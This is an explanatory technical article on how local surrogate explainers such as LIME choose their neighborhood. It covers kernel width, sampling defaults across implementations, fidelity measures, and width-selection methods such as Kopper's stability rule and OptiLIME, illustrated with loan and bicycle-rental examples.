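# Choosing the Neighborhood for Local Surrogate Explanations: Kernel Width, Sampling Distribution and Data-Aware Perturbation

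## Local surrogates and the neighborhood they are fitted on

A local surrogate explanation uses a second, much simpler model to explain one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model being explained is called the black box. The method uses only its inputs and outputs, so the black box can be a neural network, a random forest or anything else that turns inputs into numbers. The simpler model, called the local surrogate, is usually a weighted sum of a few features or a small decision tree. It has to match the black box only near the input whose prediction is being explained, which is called the instance and written x. The inputs used to fit the surrogate, together with any weights they carry, make up the neighborhood.

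Suppose a bank lends only when its model puts the chance of repayment above 0.5. An applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, owes 3,000 and has held her job for fourteen months. The model puts her chance at 0.44, so the bank refuses the loan. The model consists of several hundred decision trees, too many for anyone to read a reason from them. But the bank can query the model about a few thousand slightly different applicants, such as the same woman with a debt of 2,000, a salary of 2,600, or both. Each altered input is a perturbation. A linear model fitted to the resulting predictions has one coefficient per feature, and those coefficients are the explanation she receives.

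A customer who is refused credit may have a legal right to an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing right to explanation, but note that its interpretation is still under debate. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, point out that the customer may want to know how she differs from similar people who got credit, while a regulator examining the same model may be looking for discrimination. They argue that the two most likely need different information. In a surrogate method, the neighborhood controls which information the explanation gives.

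### The LIME objective

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. By January 2025 Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, could count more than 21,000 papers citing it. LIME defines the explanation of x as the solution of a minimization problem:

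ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The black box is f. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one chosen class, such as "will repay". The surrogate g belongs to a permitted family G, such as all linear models. The function π_x weights each perturbation by its closeness to x, and L measures how badly g matches f under those weights. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g).

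For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over a set Z of sampled perturbations, each of which appears in two forms, z and z′, explained below. The second formula is the kernel, which converts a distance D into a weight, and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets about 0.02. The weight never reaches zero, so the neighborhood has no edge.

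In the 2016 paper, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, the software minimizes only the loss, and the user picks K. So once f, G and K are fixed, only the samples in Z and the weights π_x can change the explanation.

### Masks

The loss compares f(z) with g(z′) because the two models take different inputs. The black box f takes a real input, such as a text, an image or a table row. The surrogate g takes a mask z′, a vector of zeros and ones that records which parts of the instance remain. The instance's own mask is all ones.

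Molnar's chapter explains why a classifier marks the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam. The mask has one entry for each of the comment's seven parts. The mask (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) drops "For" and "channel!", so the black box receives "Christmas Song visit my ;)" and returns a spam probability of 0.17. The mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) drops only "Christmas", and the probability stays at 0.99. Across all five variants in the chapter, the probability is 0.99 with "channel!" and 0.17 without it, and the fitted surrogate gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient.

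For images the parts are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels with similar color. An absent patch cannot just vanish, since the black box expects a full image, so something has to fill the hole. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the mapping out:

z = x ⊙ z′ + r ⊙ (1 − z′)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and r is a reference, which can be black, a blurred copy of the patch, or the patch's average color. The original patch stays where the mask is one, and the reference replaces it where the mask is zero.

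Tables are more awkward because LIME cuts each numerical feature into bins, and the mask records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the instance. If the applicant's debt of 3,000 lies in a bin from 2,000 to 3,500, a one means "debt somewhere in that bin" and a zero means "debt somewhere else". Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, observe that this mapping has no unique inverse. A mask over words corresponds to one bag of words, but a debt in a given bin could be any number in that range, so LIME has to draw one at random. Binning also makes the coefficient measure the effect of having a debt inside that bin rather than outside it, instead of the effect of owing one euro more.

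Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that a function of zeros and ones cannot properly approximate a function of real numbers, because approximation requires a shared domain. The objection matters in practice for the loan, where a surrogate on bins gives identical outputs for debts of 2,100 and 3,400, whatever the black box does between them. It matters less for text, since a word is either in the comment or not.

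### Weighted regression and the ridge penalty

Ordinary linear regression picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Weighted regression first multiplies each squared error by that sample's weight. A sample with weight 2 counts as if it appeared twice, and a sample with weight near zero hardly counts.

Ridge regression, the default surrogate in LIME's software, adds a charge for large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, state the combined problem as minimizing

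Σ π_i (y_i − βᵀz_i)² + λ‖β‖²

where y_i is the black box's answer on sample i, z_i is that sample's mask (with an extra entry for the intercept), β is the vector of coefficients and λ sets the size of the charge. The penalty pulls every coefficient toward zero and keeps the solution unique when features overlap or samples are scarce.

The penalty usually matters little. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the software sets λ to 1 and draws 5,000 samples, so for a document with a few dozen distinct words the first term is much larger than the second. Their argument assumes weights of ordinary size, but a narrow kernel can make nearly all the weights tiny, which shrinks the first term without changing λ. Tan and colleagues trace part of LIME's instability to this effect, because the penalty then dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients toward zero regardless of how the black box behaves.

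### Four choices that make a neighborhood

"Inputs near x" leaves four things open.

One choice is where to center the samples. The obvious center is the applicant, but a method can also use the average customer in the bank's data or the closest hypothetical applicant whom the model would accept. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue for the last option, because a surrogate for a classifier is supposed to trace the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class flips, and samples drawn tightly around the applicant may all fall on one side of it.

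The sampling distribution determines how the samples scatter around that center, and its spread matters as much as its shape. It can be a normal distribution for each feature, a uniform distribution over a ball, a coin toss to keep or remove each word, or a draw from the training data.

The distance D also has to be chosen. Molnar raises the question of whether one unit of one feature equals one unit of another, and for the loan there is no natural way to decide how many euros of debt equal a month of employment. D can also compare either inputs or masks, and LIME's default for tables compares masks (*Explaining the Explainer*, 2020). With the bin above, an applicant who owes 2,000 is then at distance zero from ours on debt, and one who owes 3,600 is at distance one, although 3,600 is closer to our applicant's 3,000.

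The last step is to weight the samples, which can use the exponential kernel or equal weights. PALEX, one of six methods that Poyiadzi and colleagues compare, ignores geometric distance and weights each sample by how often it and the instance share patterns that are frequent in the training data.

Weighting and sampling can in principle replace each other. Tan and colleagues prove that drawing samples from a distribution P and weighting them by π is equivalent to drawing unweighted samples from a distribution proportional to π · P, provided the penalty is rescaled to match. The equivalence concerns averages over the whole distribution, however, and with a finite number of queries the two methods can behave very differently.

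Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the neighborhoods that several methods generate for the same instance and neural network, using a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The neighborhoods looked very different, and some barely overlapped with the others. Because the methods all build a neighborhood, fit a surrogate to it and have the same stated goal, it is easy to overlook that they describe different parts of the black box.

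### Local fidelity

The usual test of a surrogate is local fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the black box's outputs around the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) require an explanation to correspond to the model's behavior "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". *ABLE* (2025), which presents another local surrogate method, requires this in the "immediate vicinity", but neither phrase specifies a radius.

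That omission makes the number meaningless. Suppose that, with everything else about the applicant fixed, the bank's model outputs 0.42 at a debt of 2,000 euros, 0.44 at 3,000 and 0.46 at 4,000, then declines to 0.20 at 10,000. A surrogate that adds 0.02 for every extra thousand euros matches the first three values exactly. At 10,000 it gives 0.58, which is wrong by 0.38 and on the wrong side of the bank's threshold. The explanation "more debt helps" is therefore faithful between 2,000 and 4,000, at least at the points checked, but badly wrong if the range extends to 10,000.

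Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, repair the definition by making the region part of the explanation. For them a local explanation is a pair (R_x, g_x): a region R_x containing x, and a simple classifier g_x meant to hold there. The local loss is the share of data points in the region on which the two models disagree:

Pr over x′ drawn from μ of [ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R_x ]

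with μ the distribution of real data. They also describe the two ends of the scale. Shrink R_x to the single point x, and a constant achieves a perfect score while telling the applicant only that she was refused, which she knew. Stretch R_x to the whole input space, and g_x has to replace f everywhere, in which case the bank could have used g_x to begin with.

Laugel and colleagues had earlier measured something similar by scoring the surrogate on points drawn uniformly from a ball around x, with a radius set by the evaluator. On the crescents, for three instances, LIME scored markedly worse in small balls than in large ones. This is surprising for a method meant to be local, and an evaluator who had tried only a large radius would have missed it. Their score also differs from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's in how the points are distributed. Uniform points fill the ball evenly, including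 parts without customers, while points from μ cluster where customers are, so two evaluators who agree on the region can still report different fidelities.

LIME returns a surrogate without specifying the region where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on Z, the samples used to fit it. This estimate can show when a linear model is too simple for the neighborhood, but not that the neighborhood was poorly chosen, because the same samples are used for fitting and evaluation.

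Han and colleagues prove that for any surrogate that fits f well on one neighborhood, there is another neighborhood on which its worst error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any member of G can achieve over the entire input space. They conclude that looking for the "best" explanation without specifying a neighborhood is futile. The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the proof builds the second neighborhood around an input where the surrogate fails, and that input may be far from x. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the bound is trivial.

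Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient learns from an explanation that doesn't specify a region where it holds. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity, by a standard measure from learning theory, of the set of functions that the black box could still be. The gradient of f at x, which is roughly what a surrogate on a vanishingly small neighborhood would return, is not informative when f may be any differentiable function, because f can have that slope at x and bend away immediately. The explanation becomes informative once somebody attests that it holds throughout a region around x.

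### How far, and how realistic

If the neighborhood is too wide, features that matter across the whole customer base obscure the ones that decided this case. Laugel and colleagues believe this happened on the crescents. Narrowing the neighborhood does not always help. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that LIME's surrogate may degenerate as σ tends to zero, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that smaller regions take more data to audit. Molnar calls the choice an unsolved problem for tabular data and can only advise trying several kernel settings to see whether the explanations make sense. In March 2026, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* still listed the kernel width, the distance and the perturbation strategy among the sensitive settings that need tuning.

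A neighborhood can contain points that don't look like real data, because real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a table with columns for age and years of employment could include a 22-year-old who has spent thirty years in the same job. The region where real data lie is the data manifold, and samples outside it are off-manifold. Marginal sampling draws each feature separately from its own distribution, so it can easily produce off-manifold samples. Conditional sampling draws the changed features from their distribution given the features held fixed, so an applicant who remains 22 gets a plausible work history. This keeps samples on the manifold, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it requires estimating the conditional distributions first, and that the two approaches yield different attributions unless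 the features are independent. The black box also returns predictions for impossible applicants, and researchers disagree about whether those predictions should be used to explain why a real applicant was denied a loan.

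## How LIME draws and weights its samples by default

When a user passes LIME's Python library a model and a row of data and leaves every other argument at its default, those defaults determine the neighborhood. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing in which samples surround the instance, and closer samples appear larger because they weigh more. Their paper generates samples by switching off entries of a mask, which suits words and image patches. In a table, a masked value, such as a debt of 3,000 euros, has to be replaced with something, and the rule for that is in the library's code.

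### Tables, step by step

The code in the source file *lime tabular* processes the training data before it explains any applicant. It splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles, then treats every column as categorical and records how often each bin occurs. If the applicant's debt bin, 2,000 to 3,500 euros, is one of these four, about 25 percent of the bank's customers fall into it.

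To build a perturbation, the code draws one bin per column, using the recorded frequencies as probabilities. This marginal sampling does not use the applicant's own values. The code then draws a number for each chosen bin from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. It passes these numbers to the black box and the mask to the surrogate. By default there are 5,000 rows, the first of which is the applicant herself.

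The distance is the Euclidean distance between masks, so a sample that differs from the applicant in m bins is at distance √m. The kernel and its width are

weight = √exp(−D² / σ²) = exp(−D² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.75√d

where d is the number of columns. The square root is missing from the formula in the 2016 paper. It raises the weight at distance σ from 0.37 to 0.61, so the same σ means a wider neighborhood in the software than on the page.

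If the loan model uses only income, debt and months of employment, σ is 1.30, and the arithmetic fits in a small table.

| Features in a different bin | Share of samples | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 0.74 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 42.2% | 0.55 | 44.3% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 0.41 | 32.9% |

A hypothetical customer who shares no bins with the applicant still gets 41 percent of the applicant's weight. This is the lowest weight the default can produce, whatever the number of columns, because the largest possible D² is d and σ² grows in proportion to d. Customers who differ from the applicant in at least two of the three features carry 77 percent of the total weight.

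These figures assume four equally full bins, but a column with many identical values fills the bins unevenly. If 60 percent of customers have no debt, two of the three cut points coincide at zero and the library merges them. An applicant without debt then shares her bin with 60 percent of the samples, and her debt changes only in the other 40 percent.

### Centered on the data or on the applicant

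Descriptions of LIME conflict on where tabular samples are centered. Ribeiro and colleagues describe sampling "around" the instance, while Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, describes global sampling in which locality comes only from the weights. Comments in the library's code support both readings. One describes a neighborhood made by "randomly perturbing features from the instance", and another describes normal draws that the code rescales with the means and standard deviations of the training data.

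Kopper's description matches the code. With binning on, the code draws samples according to the training frequencies, so every applicant gets samples from the same distribution. With binning off (`discretize_continuous=False`), the code draws a standard normal number for each numerical column, multiplies it by the column's standard deviation and adds the column's mean. The samples are therefore centered on the average applicant.

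Setting `sample_around_instance=True` makes LIME add the applicant's own value instead of the mean. The option is `False` by default and has an effect only when binning is off. If a user sets it to `True` but leaves binning on, the neighborhood stays the same and LIME gives no warning.

Even where the option works, it moves the cloud without shrinking it. Say the average debt is 5,000 euros with a standard deviation of 4,000. By default, half the samples have debts between about 2,300 and 7,700. With the option on, half lie between about 300 and 5,700. The applicant's 3,000 is now in the middle, but the samples still scatter as widely as the whole customer base. (About a tenth of the default samples have a negative debt, and with the option on it is closer to a quarter, a kind of problem that a later section takes up.)

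The documentation probably causes some of the confusion. The class description begins with sampling from a normal distribution, which LIME never does for numerical columns under the default binning. The LIME API reference repeats this description for the image explainer, where it makes little sense. The reference also lists a newer option for tables, Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random draws more evenly over their range.

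### Why the weights come out flat

A wide cloud of samples would do little harm if the kernel then discounted the distant ones. At the default width it barely does.

The calculation is simplest with binning off and an applicant who is average in every respect. The library measures numerical distances in standard deviations, so D² is a sum of d squared standard normal numbers. Each has mean 1, which makes the mean of D² equal to d. The width gives σ² = 0.5625d. A sample at the mean squared distance therefore has weight

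exp(−d / (2 · 0.5625d)) = exp(−0.889) ≈ 0.41

and d has dropped out. This is presumably the point of the square root in 0.75√d. Distances grow like √d as columns accumulate, and with a fixed width of 0.75 a typical sample in a table of 100 columns would get a weight of about e⁻⁸⁹, far too small to fit anything. With binning on, three quarters of the features change on average, D² averages 0.75d, and the typical weight is exp(−0.667), or about 0.51.

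A fit is local because near samples get more weight than far ones. The typical weight of 0.41 does not measure this contrast, since multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the fit unchanged apart from the ridge penalty. The typical weight is also lower for an applicant who is not average. If her features each lie one standard deviation from their means, the mean of D² doubles and the weight falls to 0.17. The contrast between near and far samples shrinks as d grows. For the average applicant, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), so its relative spread is √(2/d), which is 45 percent for 10 columns and 14 percent for 100. The next table gives the weights at one standard deviation either side of the mean squared distance.

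| Columns | Width σ | Weights, binning off | Weights, binning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.28 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 23.7 | 0.39 to 0.43 | 0.51 to 0.52 |

By 100 columns the kernel hardly distinguishes one sample from another. The default setting, with binning, is the flatter of the two.

The equivalence that Tan and colleagues proved makes it possible to fold the kernel into the sampling distribution and see which neighborhood the library really fits the surrogate on. With binning off, weighting a normal cloud around the data mean by this kernel gives another normal cloud. Measured from the mean in standard deviations, its center is at

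x / (1 + σ²)

and its standard deviation is √(σ² / (1 + σ²)) times the original. For 10 columns, σ² is 5.6. The center moves 15 percent of the way from the average customer to the applicant, and the cloud keeps 92 percent of its width. In the example above, the debts would center on about 4,700 euros, when the average customer owes 5,000 and the applicant 3,000. For 100 columns the center moves less than 2 percent of the way. So the samples center on the data before weighting and very nearly on the data afterwards as well.

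When binning is on, each feature in a sample falls outside the applicant's bin with probability 0.75 before weighting. With 10 columns, the kernel weighting lowers that probability to 0.73.

Because the library draws columns independently, the debt coefficient is the black box's average output over samples in the applicant's debt bin minus its average over samples outside it, leaving aside sampling noise, the ridge penalty and any features the user drops. Her income and job history affect these averages only through the kernel, which raises the weighted share of samples in her own bin from 25 to 27 percent for each of the other nine features. Another customer in the same debt bin, with twice the salary and a different career, will usually get much the same debt coefficient. If debt hurts low earners but makes no difference to high earners, the explanation mixes the two effects for both customers.

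Columns that the black box doesn't use make this worse. They increase d, and therefore σ, and every random change in them adds to the distance. Suppose the bank's table has the three features above plus 97 that the model never uses. With three columns, the kernel would lower the chance of a changed debt bin from 75 to 69 percent. With 100, it would lower the chance only to 74.8 percent, so the neighborhood on the three features the model uses is almost global.

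### The picture in the paper

The drawing in the 2016 paper shows many samples close to the cross that marks the instance, but with ten binned columns very few samples are close. Of 5,000 samples, about two on average differ from the applicant in two features or fewer, and their combined weight is about 1.7. About 280 samples share no bin with her, and their combined weight is about 116. The applicant's own row has weight 1, or 0.04 percent of the total, so the surrogate need not match the black box even on the prediction it is meant to explain. The library returns the surrogate's output for the instance, which can easily be compared with the black box's output. A large gap shows that the fit is poor at x, but a small gap is only weak evidence of a good local fit, because a global model can happen to pass through the right value.

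With LIME's default settings for tabular data, any stability against sampling noise comes from fitting thousands of samples with nearly equal weights, as in an ordinary global regression. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples, but that cannot explain the stability here, since the weights barely differ.

These sampling and weighting choices don't matter if the black box is close to linear, because a global fit is then also a good local fit. A bank using a model made of several hundred trees would have to check whether that model is close to linear.

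### Text and images

For text and images the LIME API reference gives separate defaults, and both use cosine distance.

| Data | Distance | Kernel width | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Euclidean | 0.75√d | 5,000 |
| Text | cosine | 25 | 5,000 |
| Images | cosine | 0.25 | 1,000 |

Cosine distance is based on the angle between two vectors. For a mask that keeps k of D parts, its distance from the all-ones mask is 1 − √(k/D), so it depends on how many parts are missing, not which ones. In the spam comment from Molnar's chapter, a sample without "For" is exactly as far away as a sample without "channel!", although only removing "channel!" changes the classifier's prediction.

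The widths of 25 and 0.25 describe the same kernel if LIME multiplies text distances by 100 before applying the width of 25, so that a cosine distance of 0.3 becomes 30. The API reference does not give the scale. Without this scaling, a width of 25 would push every weight above 0.999, and the kernel would have almost no effect.

LIME's default neighborhood looks most like the drawing when the data is text. Text samples start from the instance, because LIME can alter a document only by hiding some of its words. By default, the library hides every occurrence of a chosen word at once. In Ribeiro and colleagues' recipe, the number of words to draw is also random, with every number equally likely, which produces the near samples that tables lack. For a comment with seven parts, roughly one sample in seven is missing a single part. With the square-root kernel and an effective width of 0.25, that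 sample gets a weight of 0.96, while a sample with only one part left gets 0.05.

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what the default text explainer returns, using the code from October 2020 and leaving out feature selection. For a linear black box, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value in the document (its frequency there, scaled down if many documents contain it). For simple decision trees, they prove that the words that determine the prediction get large coefficients. These results are reassuring, but they cover models whose behavior is already easy to understand.

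For images, LIME's default superpixels come from the quickshift algorithm, and removed superpixels are usually filled with gray or their average color, according to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. The `hide_color` parameter controls the fill, but the LIME API reference doesn't document it beyond the placeholder "TODO".

The tidymodels manual for LIME's R version gives defaults of 50 superpixels and a removal probability of 0.5, so most samples keep about half the image. The chance that a sample loses five superpixels or fewer is about two in a billion, so a run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none apart from the original. At half an image, the cosine distance is 0.29, and the square-root kernel with a width of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.50. One standard deviation either side, the weights are 0.39 and 0.62. The sampler almost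 never produces images with as few as five superpixels missing or as many as 45, which the kernel would weight very differently.

### Other packages, other defaults

LIME's defaults differ between Python and R, so "LIME with default settings" is ambiguous unless the implementation is named. For tables, the tidymodels manual for the R version lists 5,000 samples, as in Python, but gives Gower's distance as the default. This distance scales the difference in each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and then averages the results, so it never exceeds 1, however many columns there are. Kopper gives the R default as an exponential kernel with a width of √d, without Python's factor of 0.75. This width suits Euclidean distances, where dropping the factor would raise the typical weight for an average applicant from 0.41 to 0.61. With Gower's distance, however, every weight in a 10-column table would be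 at least 0.95. R users who want a particular neighborhood should therefore set both the distance and the width.

A reimplementation by Euranova has an option with the same name, `sample_around_instance`, but turns it on by default. Two researchers who both keep the default can therefore center their samples on different points.

DIANNA, a Python package, wraps the original explainers but changes their default kernel widths. Its *lime_tabular* uses 25, whatever the number of columns. The original rule reaches 25 only at about 1,100 columns, so tables with fewer columns get even more uniform weights than the ones above. With 10 binned columns, a sample that shares no bin with the applicant gets a weight of 0.99. *lime_image* also uses 25, where the original uses 0.25. Cosine distances between masks cannot exceed 1, so all image samples get practically the same weight, and the coin tosses alone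 determine the neighborhood.

ELI5, another Python package with its own version of LIME, samples non-text data from a kernel density estimate, a continuous distribution made by smoothing the observed data. Its documentation warns that changing the neighborhood's size can reverse the explanation.

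## What changing the kernel width does to an explanation

Two kernel widths can give the same applicant opposite explanations. In the earlier example, the score rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand euros of debt up to 4,000, where it reaches 0.46, then falls to 0.20 at 10,000. A narrow kernel around the applicant's debt of 3,000 gives a slope of +0.02. If the fall after 4,000 is a straight line, a kernel wide enough to weight all debts between 2,000 and 10,000 equally gives a slope of −0.033. Each slope is correct for its neighborhood, but the explanation changes from "more debt helps" to "more debt hurts".

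Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured how often such reversals happen on real data. They trained a random forest on 80 percent of a German credit dataset with 1,000 people and 20 features, then ran LIME on the rest at two widths: the median distance between pairs of data points, and half that distance. Halving the width changed the sign of 20 percent of the coefficients. Some of those changes may be sampling noise, since a coefficient close to zero can switch sign between two runs at the same width, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

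### The two limits

As σ grows, all weights approach 1 and the weighted regression becomes an ordinary regression on all the samples, which gives the best line for the whole sampling distribution. By default, LIME draws tabular samples from the same distribution for every applicant, so in this limit they all get the same line. The difference between that line and the right local line is bias, which drawing more samples does not reduce.

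As σ shrinks, the bias usually falls, but fewer samples carry much weight. The effective sample size, (Σπ)² / Σπ², measures this. It equals the number of samples if all weights are equal and 1 if a single sample carries all the weight. The table gives approximate values for an applicant who is average on every feature, using 5,000 samples drawn with binning off, the library's kernel, and distances in standard deviations.

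| Kernel width | 1 column | 3 columns | 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,080 | 6 |
| 1 | 4,330 | 3,250 | 1,150 |
| Default, 0.75√d | 3,840 | 4,000 | 4,460 |

With ten columns and a kernel width of 0.5, the surrogate has to fit eleven coefficients, one per column plus the intercept, from about six effective samples. Each run draws new samples, and a different handful lands near the applicant, so the coefficients vary between runs. This variation is the explanation's variance. At a width of 0.1, only the applicant's own row still counts, so the surrogate cannot estimate any slopes.

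The same width can be reasonable for one table and useless for another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) fixes the width at 0.1 "to preserve locality" and draws 200 samples per instance. Whether enough of those samples keep sufficient weight to fit a linear model depends on how far they scatter and how many columns the table has.

### Simulations with a known answer

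Kopper varied the width on simulated data, where the right local coefficients are known. He used LIME's R version with Euclidean distance and binning turned off. With Gower's distance, the July 2019 R version bypassed the kernel, so changing the width did not change the explanation.

In the simplest simulation, the target follows a sine-like curve in one feature, and a second feature is pure noise. Kopper trained a random forest on these data and picked an instance where the predictions locally follow a line with intercept 60 and slope −4.5. LIME finds that line at a kernel width of 0.08. At a width of 2, the intercept averages −2.84 and the slope 0.64, so the prediction appears to rise with the feature when it actually falls there.

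Kopper averaged many LIME runs at each width because single runs varied. Widths of 0.05 and 0.1 gave good local lines, while 0.5, 1 and 2 gave nearly global ones. At 0.25 and 0.3, the line was neither global nor very local. He saw the same pattern at a second instance, where the right local slope is positive. With two features, the default width is about 1.4 in R and 1.1 in Python, both in the range that gave nearly global lines.

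Width hardly matters if the black box is linear. Kopper simulated three moderately correlated features with coefficients 4, −3 and 5 and used a linear regression as the black box. Every width gave coefficients close to the true ones, except very small widths, which failed completely.

The ridge penalty is a more likely cause of failure at small widths than the one Kopper expected, which was that the surrogate would fit noise. A linear regression's predictions contain no noise, and without a penalty, four samples that do not lie in a common plane are enough to recover its four coefficients exactly, however small their weights. When the weights are tiny, though, the penalty can outweigh the data. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue more generally in *OptiLIME* that LIME's samples lie exactly on the black box's surface, so a penalty designed for noisy data can only distort the fit, and they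 recommend ordinary linear regression instead.

Even for a linear model, changing one of LIME's parameters can make the coefficient of an important feature vanish, according to a theoretical analysis by Garreau and Luxburg that Amoukou and Brunel cite.

In the next simulation, the first feature has a slope of 5 when its value is below 5 and a slope of 0 above that. The other two features keep coefficients of −4 and 3. The black box is a MARS model, which is built from connected linear pieces and can reproduce this shape. Kopper examined four instances, two on each side of this change in slope, and found that LIME recovered the first feature's slope only at kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7, with an upper limit that varied by instance.

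Above that range, the coefficient drifts toward 2.5, the average slope over the whole domain. The black box does not have this slope anywhere. At widths below 0.1, the coefficient varies so much over 100 repeated fits that a single run is unreliable. The default widths for three features, 1.7 in R and 1.3 in Python, are well above the usable range.

Kopper then gave the second feature three slopes: −4 below a value of 4, 3 between 4 and 6, and −3 above 6. The range of good widths became much smaller. This is to be expected, because the middle piece is only two units long and a neighborhood that extends past either end includes samples where the function slopes downward instead of upward.

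Kopper's rule, derived from these cases, is to use the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients. It works in the simulations because the coefficients become stable at a smaller width than the one at which the fit becomes global.

### The bicycle data

On real data that gap may not exist. Kopper trained a random forest to predict how many bicycles a company in Washington, D.C. rents out each day, from features such as temperature, humidity and season. He limited each explanation to three features. For widths from almost 0 to 20, he ran LIME repeatedly and counted how often it selected each feature. At a trustworthy width, LIME should select the same features almost every time.

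At large widths, LIME always selected temperature and humidity, and added either wind speed or season depending on the day. This small disagreement is odd, since the surrogates for all days should approach the same one as the width grows. Kopper explains that wind speed and season are about equally important globally, which would let small differences determine which one is selected. At very small widths, most features were almost equally likely to appear.

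A few days had a usable range in between. On one of them, widths between 0.5 and 1 seemed to give a stable selection of temperature, wind speed and the weather situation. On other days, including two that Kopper plots, the selection stayed unstable until the width was large enough to give the global one. On such days his rule returns the global surrogate, because that is the first stable explanation it finds.

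Kopper thinks the forest's predictions may be too complex for a surrogate that is both local and stable, and he notes that nobody knows the right answer for the days being explained. A model may also have little local behavior to find. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) suggests this for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, where a more local neighborhood revealed no additional structure. A practitioner who sees a stable global explanation and an unstable local one cannot easily tell which of these situations applies.

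### How OptiLIME selects a width

Kopper's rule starts with narrow kernels and widens them until the coefficients stabilize. For each instance, OptiLIME instead searches for the widest kernel that still fits well.

Visani and colleagues measure fit with R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. To measure stability, they run LIME several times with the same settings and compute two indices, each ranging from 0 to 1. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal from run to run.

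They first studied how R² and the stability of the coefficients depend on the width, using 20 points from the curve y = x · sin(x) + 10 and a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to those points as the black box. As the width grew, R² fell and stability rose. Both relationships were noisy, but smooth S-shaped curves matched them closely, with average errors across the points of 0.005 for R² and 0.026 for stability.

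OptiLIME relies on this pattern. The user first chooses a target fit T, such as 0.9, and the method then searches for the width σ that maximizes

l(σ) = R²(σ) if R²(σ) ≤ T

l(σ) = 2T − R²(σ) if R²(σ) > T

With a target T of 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.85 and one that gives 0.95 both score 0.85. The score peaks where R² is exactly 0.9. If R² falls steadily as the kernel widens, this peak is at the widest kernel that meets the target. If stability also rises steadily with width, the same kernel is the most stable one that meets the target.

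Every trial width requires a new LIME run, and the result is noisy, so Visani and colleagues use Bayesian optimization. This technique starts with some random widths, builds a statistical model of the scores they achieve, and uses that model to pick the next width to try. On the curve, 20 random trials and 40 refinements converged on a width near 0.3. (Their formula divides the squared distance by the width itself instead of its square. In the Python library's kernel, 0.3 would correspond to a σ of about 0.39.)

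Visani and colleagues then applied the method to a gradient-boosted tree model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years, trained on NHANES I, a medical dataset with 79 features for 14,407 people. They show explanations for two randomly chosen people, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age raises the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the target and was less stable. They attribute this to the model probably being less linear around that person. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

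Part of the difference between 3.56 and 0.79 could come from the kernel widths, because the two explanations use different widths as well as describing different people. It is also medically plausible that a year matters more at 65 than at 49, but two people are a small sample. Refitting both explanations at both widths would separate the effect of the width from the effect of the person.

### Whether fit can choose a width

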